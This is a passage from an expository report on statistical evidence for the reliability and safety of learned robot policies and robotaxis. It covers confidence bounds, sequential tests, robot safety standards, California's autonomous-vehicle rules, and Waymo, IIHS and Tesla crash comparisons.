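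Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, applied a slightly tighter bound to policies learned from human demonstrations. The method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes before calculating the bound. They tested an arm trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, in scenes with objects absent from its training. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials (76%) when none of the new objects was red, and in 4 of 50 when one was. For the scenes without a new red object, the lower bound on its true success rate was 64.1%. A user who requires 60% could therefore accept the robot for those scenes, but not for scenes with a new red object.

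For 38 successes, the limit can fall anywhere from about 64% to 66% depending on the random number, and the lowest value is the Clopper–Pearson bound. An assessor should probably use Clopper–Pearson despite its slightly lower limit, because two laboratories with identical results will then report the same limit.

Vincent and colleagues also checked their bound in simulation. For each of five tasks, they calculated 100 bounds, each from 40 trials, and compared them with a success rate measured in 1,000 trials. The bounds were correct 90% to 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. The same experiments showed that it is hard to guess which changes will affect a policy's performance. Recolouring a can and the floor made one policy perform much worse, while recolouring a cube hardly affected another.

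The bound holds only for the conditions in the trials, and only if the trials are independent. Repeating the same few starting positions weakens the bound. Suppose a laboratory runs ten trials from each of five positions, and results from the same position have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for effective sample size, the 50 trials provide about as much evidence as 14 independent trials for a claim about starting positions in general.

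### Comparing two policies

Most laboratories want to know whether a new policy beats an old one. If the true success rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$, the number of trials needed for each policy is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}.$$

At 5% significance and 80% power, the squared term in the numerator is $(1.96+0.84)^2 = 7.85$. Distinguishing a policy with an 80% success rate from one with a 90% success rate then takes $7.85\times0.25/0.01$, or about 200 trials of each. With 20 trials of each, there is a 25% chance that the worse policy does at least as well as the better one. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials of each, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). More trials are needed because results vary more when the success rate is near 50%.

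Good policies are harder to compare because the differences between their success rates are small. Telling a 90% success rate from 95% takes about 430 trials of each policy, and telling 98% from 99% takes about 2,300, even though the better policy fails half as often as the other in both cases.

Recording more than success or failure can reduce the number of trials needed. Arkhangelskiy, who works at the company behind the PhAIL benchmark, measures how long each operation takes and compares the policies' full distributions of times. In one comparison, 25 trials of each policy on each object were enough to tell two policies apart. He estimates that a test of success rates would need 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials per object to detect a difference of five percentage points. But the reduction depends on the policies differing in speed, and a faster policy is not necessarily more reliable.

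### Stopping early without cheating

Checking the results after every trial and stopping once they are convincing can overstate a robot's success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time. The chance of 20 successes in a planned test of 20 trials is 1.2%. If the laboratory instead restarts its count after each failure, it will see 20 successes in a row after about 430 trials on average. If it reported only those 20, they would appear to support a success rate of at least 86%, although the true rate is 80%.

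The same thing happens when evaluators compare two policies. If the policies are equally good and the evaluators apply an ordinary 5% test to all the data so far after each of ten equal batches of trials, they will find a "significant" difference about 19% of the time. If they keep adding batches and testing indefinitely, they are certain to find one eventually.

A sequential test lets evaluators check the results repeatedly by applying a stricter standard at each check. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for small numbers of trials. The evaluators first choose a maximum, say 50 trials of each policy, and an error limit of 5%, which STEP spreads evenly over the 50 trials. Before the experiment starts, a computer checks every possible score for the two policies after each trial and marks those at which the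 evaluators may stop. It marks as many as possible while ensuring that two equally good policies have at most a 1% chance of reaching a marked score by trial 10, and at most a 5% chance by trial 50.

In a towel-folding task, an early version of a policy succeeded in 28 of 50 trials and a later version in 46. STEP would have allowed the evaluators to stop after 19 trials of each, saving 62 of the 100 trials. Across three simulated tasks, a fixed plan would have taken 1,500 trials per policy. STEP needed 392, up to 32% fewer than the best-known older sequential tests, which needed 554 and 578.

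Early stopping helps much less when the success rates being compared are close. Snyder and colleagues ran one policy 100 times in each of two mixes of scenes, where distracting objects appeared more often in one mix than in the other. The policy succeeded in 68% of trials in the easier mix and 59% in the harder one, and no method gave a conclusive result on whether the difference was real. They estimate that a test would need to allow up to about 500 trials in each mix. An inconclusive test does not show that two policies are equally good.

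Another kind of sequential test works like a series of bets. *Beyond Binary Success* starts with a capital of 1 and stakes part of it in each round on the new policy. If $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies in that round, the capital changes as

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,[\,1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\,],$$

where $\xi$ is the share at stake, which the evaluators must choose before seeing the scores. If the new policy is no better, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluators can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and keep the error rate below 5%. With half the capital at stake, eight rounds in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 26$.

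The scores can also give partial credit, for example for completing four of six steps. The paper applied this to an earlier comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which used 500 real trials on five tasks. STEP would have needed 376 of those trials and found a difference on only two tasks. With partial credit, the betting test needed 286 and found a difference on four. An older version of the betting test needed 260. But partial credit doesn't measure how often a policy finishes the task, and a policy that completes more steps may not finish more often.

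### Toyota's evaluation and the benchmarks of 2026

The Toyota data come from one of the most careful evaluations so far. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) compared policies trained from scratch on one task with policies trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks and then adapted to single tasks. The evaluation included 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition.

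The evaluators did not know which policy they were running. They tried every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next, so that a change in lighting would affect all of them. To restore an arrangement, they matched the live camera picture to a stored image. A separate group rechecked about 27% of the trials and disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.3% of those. That disagreement rate is low enough for comparing policies with success rates near 50%, but too high for measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000.

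Across all tasks, the adapted policies did better than those trained from scratch. On a breakfast-table task, an adapted policy did better with 15% of the demonstrations than one trained from scratch did with all of them. The evidence was weaker for single tasks, where success rates differed significantly in only 6 of the 13 real comparisons. This is to be expected with 50 trials per policy. If one policy succeeds half the time, the other has to be about 26 percentage points better for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

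The Toyota team warns that its absolute success rates mean little, because it deliberately made the tasks hard to reveal differences between policies. An assessor instead needs tasks as difficult as those the robot will face in service.

Benchmarks published in 2026 are larger, and general-purpose policies do badly on them. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies on 18 real tasks, with ten trials per task. By July, the best policy had succeeded in 23 of 180 trials, or 12.8%, while people steering the same robots remotely succeeded every time. The runner-up had 13 successes, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The ranking on any single task is nearly meaningless. In stacking bowls, the runner-up succeeded seven times and the leader six.

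The largest evaluation on real robots is *RoboColosseum* (November 2026). It compared five vision-language-action policies and three general AI agents on four types of robot, in 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites. The evaluators again did not know which system was which. The general agents did about as well as the specialised policies, but none completed unfamiliar tasks reliably. In a separate test on a humanoid, policies were given 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks, and none completed any of the tasks.

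Results from 5,699 trials at 124 sites are far more varied than results from the same number of trials on one table would be. Even so, 5,699 runs of a single policy without a failure would only support a claim that its failure rate is below about one in 1,900. Adding simulated trials has reduced the number of real trials needed by about a fifth in some experiments, which is too little to change the order of magnitude.

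### Task success is not safety

None of these numbers measures safety. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that benchmarks for general-purpose policies test how well the policies cope with new conditions, not their repeatability, speed or safety.

A policy's success rate does not measure its safety, because some failures are harmless and a robot can complete a task dangerously. In one of Toyota's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, an adapted policy succeeded in a third of its 200 trials, largely because in 89 of them the robot never moved from its starting position. A kitchen robot that puts a knife in the drawer, by contrast, has completed its task even if it swung the blade past someone's face. Training that robot to succeed more often could make it more dangerous if the faster route to the drawer passes closer to people.

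Some scoring rules combine task failures with safety events. Arkhangelskiy counts both a safety stop and an item that the robot drops and never picks up as permanent failures. This makes sense for measuring productivity, but an assessor would have to separate a dropped towel from an arm that nearly hit something.

Safety failures therefore need to be defined and counted separately from task failures. Suppose a robot arm works near people for 50 trials, completes 45 tasks and touches nobody. The trials support a success rate of at least 80% and a contact rate of at most 6% per trial. But if nobody stood within the arm's reach, they provide no evidence about contact. Supporting a limit of one contact in 100,000 trials would take 300,000 trials without contact, the same number as for the warehouse robot.

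### Fences, speed limits and force limits

Factories have used robots for decades without such tests, because other equipment keeps people safe whatever the robot's program does. The simplest example is a fence with a gate that cuts power to the arm when opened. The policy could then move the arm at random without hurting anyone outside, provided the fence can stop anything the arm might throw. The assessor then needs a failure rate for the gate switch and the power cut-off. A machine can open and close a gate 30,000 times, which is enough to support a failure rate of one in 10,000.

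A sensor can stop a robot arm when someone comes too close. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at up to 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The sensor takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers up to 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it begins to brake and 0.15 metres while braking. The sensor must therefore trigger at a distance of at least 0.89 metres, plus a margin for its own error. Engineers can measure the stopping time at full speed and full load in an afternoon.

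Speed and force limits make contact less harmful. A 100-kilogram warehouse robot has 200 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second and 12.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second. Limiting the motors' force restricts how hard an arm can press on a hand. As with an aircraft's safety monitor, a separate component that the policy cannot override has to enforce these limits.

The limits protect people less well from what the robot is holding. A gentle push is dangerous if the gripper holds a screwdriver, and a slow arm can still spill boiling water. Engineers can list such hazards in advance for a factory robot that handles one part all day. A robot running a general-purpose policy may pick up whatever someone asks for, so either the operator restricts the objects within its reach or the safety case relies partly on the policy's decisions and needs data to show that they are safe.

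### What robot standards cover

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1: Industrial robots* (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and a second part covers its installation and use. The 2025 revision, the first major one since 2011, mainly aimed to make the functional safety requirements explicit, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. Functional safety concerns the parts of a control system that must work for people to stay safe, such as an emergency stop. A developer can keep a learned policy out of those parts and let it choose movements only within the limits they enforce, in which case the evidence about the policy mostly concerns whether it is useful.

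This standard does not apply to consumer or service robots. ISO is revising its 12-year-old requirements for personal care robots, and the draft covers identifying hazards and assessing risks. But it sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). The draft therefore gives home robot manufacturers little help in deciding how many trials are enough.

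Humanoids present a harder problem because cutting the power makes them fall. In a study of humanoids, IEEE (2025) pointed out that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing. The British standards body BSI lists the gaps: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply in factories.

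ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to close this gap for industrial sites. ISO's page for the standard lists it as a committee draft. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. Its publisher, Novanta, makes robot components and takes part in the drafting. China already has a national standard for humanoids. *Standards and Regulations*, on the trade site Robot Today, describes it as certifying the robot's intelligence, whereas North American practice certifies the workspace.

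When a humanoid relies on a learned policy to stay upright, a fence can protect people outside it, but no emergency stop can protect someone standing next to the robot. That person's safety depends on how often the robot falls, which can only be determined from data. To show with 95% confidence that it falls in at most one working shift in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 shifts without a fall.

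## How driverless vehicles have been approved, and what their record shows

An emergency stop does little to protect a pedestrian in the path of a driverless car, so the pedestrian's safety also depends on the car's failure rate, which only data can establish. Robotaxis (driverless taxis) have now driven enough miles to measure some of these rates, but regulators allowed them on the road with much less evidence.

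### What California requires before launch

A company in California needs three permits in turn: one for testing with a safety driver at the wheel, one for testing without a driver, and one for commercial service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April that require light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles in each of the two test phases and heavy ones 500,000. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, adds that low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 and that no other state requires a specific number of test miles.

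The rules set a distance. If a vehicle covers that distance without a reported crash, the failure-free formula gives these limits at 95% confidence:

| Vehicle | Miles per phase | Crash rate shown | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed | 10,000 | at most 1 in 3,300 miles | up to 158 times as high |
| Light | 50,000 | at most 1 in 17,000 miles | up to 32 times as high |
| Heavy | 500,000 | at most 1 in 167,000 miles | up to 3 times as high |

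The last column uses RAND's figure for human drivers, one reported crash in about 526,000 miles. A light vehicle that crashes ten times as often still has a 39% chance of completing a 50,000-mile phase without a reported crash. Driving that distance without a death provides almost no evidence about the death rate, since it is compatible with a rate 5,500 times the human one. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so together they cover 50,000 miles in about two hours.

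The mileage requirement can therefore exclude only very bad systems, so the department otherwise relies on the safety case, in which applicants must argue that their hardware, software and operations are safe. The department may ask outside experts to review that argument. After launch, it can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. Companies must report miles driven, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Officials could use these powers to let a fleet expand in stages as its record grows, although the department's announcement gives no formula for doing so.

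### Approval without a required failure rate

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, lists in detail the topics that a safety case should cover. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that track safety in service. It does not set a number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate, so developers have to choose and defend both.

Waymo has published the criteria it uses to approve a new software release, which cover the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour and operations. It says it checks every new configuration against them. In collision-avoidance tests, it compares the software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is looking at the danger. This benchmark is stricter than the average for human drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone.

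The goal of these criteria is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which has no numerical threshold. Koopman objects that regulators apply it mainly through recalls, which require an identifiable defect. A car that crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason would not be recalled. The concept helps remove known faults, but an assessor also needs a limit on the overall crash rate.

The US government does not approve car designs before sale. Manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand a recall afterwards. A bill before Congress in spring 2026, the SELF-DRIVE Act, would stop states from restricting automated vehicles whose manufacturer has a safety case. The law firm Sidley considered the bill's prospects uncertain. If the bill passed, it could call California's mileage requirement into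 question.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, but the Act attaches no failure rate to it. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane while a driver remains available, sets numerical requirements for single manoeuvres. For example, when a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to impact is more than 0.35 seconds plus the speed difference in metres per second divided by 12. At a difference of 12 metres per second, that is 1.35 seconds. Engineers can check this quickly on a test track, but the result does not show how often the car will fail in traffic.

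### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. They drove them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the crash counts and compares them with what human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its published differences imply these totals:

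| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The Waymo column comes from crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. For the human column, Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It then raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

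The comparison also uses the rate of crashed vehicles instead of the rate of crashes. If two human drivers collide after driving 100 miles each, the crash rate is one per 200 miles, but the crashed-vehicle rate is one per 100 miles. A robotaxi company records a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the fair benchmark. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using RAND's crash rate, as in the table for California, therefore makes a robotaxi fleet look worse than it is compared with human drivers.

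Three serious crashes are few, but the difference from 58 is far too large to be chance. An exact Poisson calculation shows that the data are compatible with a reduction of 85% to 99%. The count itself is the larger source of doubt, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and leaves a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were serious, the count would double and the reduction would fall to 90%.

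Waymo's advantage over human drivers differs greatly by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and its software has less control over them because the other vehicle is usually the one that fails to stop.

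### The insurance institute's comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison without correcting the human figures for unreported crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports on driverless and supervised test vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and then removing scrapes in car parks and crashes under manual control left 736 crashes.

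Most of those were too minor for a human driver to report. The three researchers read each written description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the crash. At least two had to agree on the answer, and they discussed the cases where this didn't happen. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a Waymo car without a driver. Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

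These judgements are subjective, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 reportable crashes, rather than the 64 the researchers counted. They rejected 308 other incidents involving its driverless cars as too minor, and 139 of those would have to be reportable to make the two rates equal. Only 25 of the 64 crashes were a definite "yes", and counting those alone would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human rate.

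The table gives crashes per million miles from both comparisons, with Waymo's rate first and the human rate second. Waymo's figures run to June 2026, and its total includes Atlanta.

| City | IIHS, all reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 and 4.63 | 0.25 and 1.33 | 0.56 and 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 and 2.40 | 0.31 and 1.27 | 0.67 and 6.71 |
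| Los Angeles | 1.16 and 4.01 | 0.39 and 1.73 | 0.86 and 2.49 |
| Austin | 3.60 and 3.48 | 0 and 1.42 | 0.52 and 3.25 |
| All | 1.28 and 4.06 | 0.28 and 1.49 | 0.67 and 3.77 |

Austin is the only city where IIHS found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. The difference was 3%, based on two Waymo crashes in about 560,000 miles. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high, so the Austin data could not have shown a difference in either direction. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and had about 11 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 68.

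San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's comparison, 90%, but the smallest reduction in all crashes in the IIHS one, 35%. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting could explain the second figure. Most of the discrepancy comes from the benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is over five times the IIHS one, partly because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and partly because it gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area.

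Waymo's weighting is the better method in principle, because a taxi spends most of its time in the centre, but it makes the size of the reduction depend on a statistical model. Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 is still 47% lower than the IIHS figure of 1.27 for human drivers, even though this comparison is unfair to Waymo because Waymo and the IIHS count injuries differently. The evidence that Waymo has a lower injury rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the difference.

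The two comparisons also differ on cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the true rate could be from 0.4 to 3.7 times the human one. Waymo's larger data set has nine injury crashes with cyclists, where 65 were expected. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concludes that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which is a fair reading for crashes and injuries.

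### Has Waymo shown that it causes fewer deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash through 2024. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes one on 19 January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes another in September 2025, when a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was leaving the road to park. The rider landed in front of a second car and later died in hospital.

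Waymo's cars were thus involved in at least two fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles. The 95% upper limit on the expected number, $\mu$, is the value at which two or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\mu}\left(1+\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{2}\right)=0.05, \qquad \mu = 6.3.$$

Dividing by the distance gives at most 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The observed rate is 0.74.

RAND's test requires 275 million miles of driving to show that driverless vehicles have a death rate no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven almost exactly that distance, but the test allows no deaths. A version that allows two deaths requires 578 million miles.

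However, RAND's benchmark counts each death once, while Waymo's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, no matter how many other vehicles were involved. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. In the same urban areas, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

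Waymo's cars are therefore probably involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the data do not quite show this at 95% confidence. The benchmark is also rough, because it comes from earlier years and whole urban areas. One crash could also make a large difference. With two fatal crashes, the 95% limit would fall to the IIHS human rate at 285 million miles, which Waymo's fleet would reach within about four weeks. With three, it would take 351 million miles.

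A third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026 (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026). According to Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026), an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed to 5 miles per hour. The crash does not belong in the calculation above, because Dallas is not one of the five areas and the crash happened after June. An assessor who included it would also have to add the miles driven in Dallas and everywhere else since June.

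Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, counts the first two crashes differently, dividing each death by the number of vehicles involved. He assigns Waymo a third of one death and a seventh of the other, or 0.47 in total. The shares for all vehicles then add up to the number of people killed. At roughly 100 million miles, he considered Waymo's record comparable to that of human drivers but thought there was far too little data to be confident.

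His comparison is too harsh on Waymo. He compares Waymo's share, 0.47 deaths, with 0.63, the probability that a human driver would have had at least one fatal crash over that distance. The right figure to compare with is the expected number of such crashes, which is 1, so Waymo's share was about half the human figure. He is right about the lack of data, since a single death in a one-car crash would have tripled Waymo's total.

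Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but they cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have, and the software may have other kinds.

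### New software and new cities

Waymo's record is also open to Koopman's objection that past miles may not be valid evidence for new software, equipment or service areas. Waymo replies that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety technology, and that its recent miles outweigh the older ones because the fleet has grown. It adds that it uses separate release tests, not the crash record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough.

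Waymo's fleet is now large enough to partly check directly whether recent versions are worse. In June 2026, Waymo published totals up to the end of March. Subtracting these from its totals up to the end of June leaves about 51 million miles driven in three months. Its cars had roughly 28 injury crashes in those miles, about 83% fewer than the 162 or so that human drivers would have had. They apparently had no serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had eight. These figures are approximate because Waymo rounds its percentages, but they show no sign that recent versions are worse.

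A quarter's data can still include several updates, and the main concern is how soon a bad one would show. If an update suddenly made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, then at 4 million miles a week, injury crashes would rise from about three a week to 15, and the company would probably notice within days. Serious-injury crashes would rise to a little under one a week, which might take a few weeks to recognise. Fatal crashes would rise to about one every 11 weeks, which is too rare to provide a useful warning.

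New cities raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had about seven injury crashes by June 2026, where human drivers would have had 56 over the same distance. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes there. Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, because its cars had none. But human drivers would have had only about two, and when two are expected, there is a 15% chance of having none. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less. None of the five areas has appreciable snow, so the record provides little evidence about how the cars would perform in a Chicago winter.

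### Remote staff and empty cars

Another objection is that Waymo's cars can request information from remote employees in confusing situations. Waymo says that remote assistance has always been part of the design and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice. This is a reasonable reply as long as the safety claim is about the whole service. But the crash rate is evidence for the software and the staff together, so the miles already driven would be weaker evidence if the company halved the number of assistants per car, or if a power cut made hundreds of cars request help at once.

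A US Senate hearing revealed that some of the remote assistants who support robotaxis work abroad. California's new rules require remote assistants to hold a driving licence and complete training, but they do not require companies to show how crash rates depend on the number of assistants.

Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Six of those 31 were in crashes that injured someone or whose outcome was unclear from the reports, compared with 15 of the 33 cars with passengers. If the proportion had been the same for empty cars as for those with passengers, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Raising the robotaxis' injury rate by the same proportion would put it 74% below the human rate, instead of 81%.

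The bias therefore explains only a small part of the difference. Waymo supports this with data on airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with an airbag deployment are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, unless robotaxis also increase traffic.

### Which human drivers?

The choice of human benchmark can favour either driverless cars or human drivers. Koopman objects that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, and the point about old cars can be checked with insurance data. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for human-driven cars. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

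Nobody has made an equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because no data set records how many miles they drive. The same gap affects comparisons with professional drivers. The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the finding. Waymo says that no public data on taxis and ride-hailing would allow a proper comparison. In Waymo's data, human injury rates are more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so comparing fleets from different cities can mislead unless the comparison adjusts for location.

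### Blame and the crashes that the statistics omit

Some supporters of robotaxis want to count only the crashes that a robotaxi caused. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, someone hit it from another direction. Responsibility seemed mixed or unclear in four others.

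Koopman argues that safety counts should not exclude crashes because another driver was to blame. A car that brakes without reason might be rear-ended twice as often, and its passengers would be injured even though the law blamed the drivers behind. Companies also write their own crash reports and have an incentive to blame someone else. His argument is sound, and both Waymo and IIHS count crashes regardless of fault, but the effect he describes does not appear in their results. IIHS found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, although with only 13 cases the difference is not quite statistically significant.

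The statistics leave out some harm that robotaxis may help to cause. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so Waymo's comparison excludes the crash. Waymo counts only crashes involving contact with its cars because police data on human drivers are limited in the same way. This makes the two sets of data comparable, but it excludes a type of crash that may be more common with cars that stop when they cannot handle a situation.

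A fleet with a low average crash rate can still have a known fault. In May 2026, Waymo filed a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives loss of control as the danger. Floods are too rare to affect the crash rate in most months. Federal investigators are also examining a collision from January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes an empty Waymo hitting a nine-year-old who was crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a human driver would have. The investigators may still conclude that it should have been driving more slowly near a school at drop-off time.

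Koopman calls such patterns risk hot spots. Under his conditions for approval, vehicles that pass stopped school buses or block fire engines would fail, however safe they were on average. Checking for hot spots is a sensible addition to measuring the crash rate, because an assessor can find and correct a specific fault long before it causes enough injuries to affect the totals noticeably.

### Tesla and the companies that publish less

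Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with a system that steers and brakes while they supervise, and the company uses recordings from these cars for training. In 2016 its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected worldwide regulatory approval to take about 6 billion miles of driving. In January 2026 he estimated that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data.

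Training miles do not measure a failure rate, and supervised miles measure it only for the car and driver together. Suppose one version of the software makes an error every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash unless the driver caught it, and drivers catch 99% of these errors. A second version makes such an error every 1,000 miles, but its drivers are more alert and catch 99.9%. Both versions crash once per million miles, but without a driver the second would crash ten times as often as the first. Supervision also carries its own risks. IIHS warns that the monotony tires drivers and that many trust such systems too much.

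Tesla could learn more by counting the moments when drivers intervene and working out what would have happened otherwise. To convince outsiders, it would need to publish those counts and its method. Its robotaxi service, which began in Austin in the summer of 2025 with an employee in each car, provides more direct evidence. Futurism's *Wreck Less* reports three crashes in the first month, over about 7,000 miles. Because the count is so small, the true rate could be as low as one crash in 11,000 miles. Waymo's driverless cars had one crash, including minor ones, in about 134,000 miles in the IIHS data up to 2024. The figures are not fully comparable, because IIHS excluded incidents off public roads. One month with 10 to 20 cars also doesn't show how safe Tesla's service is now.

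Tesla's later record is difficult to judge. The company reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to the middle of March 2026, according to Understanding AI, but it removes almost all the important details from its federal reports. The significance of the months without injury crashes depends on how far the vehicles drove. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so about 920,000 driverless miles without one would show a lower rate at 95% confidence. In 100,000 miles, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 72% chance of no injury crash. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report its miles by month and location, separately for driverless and supervised operation.

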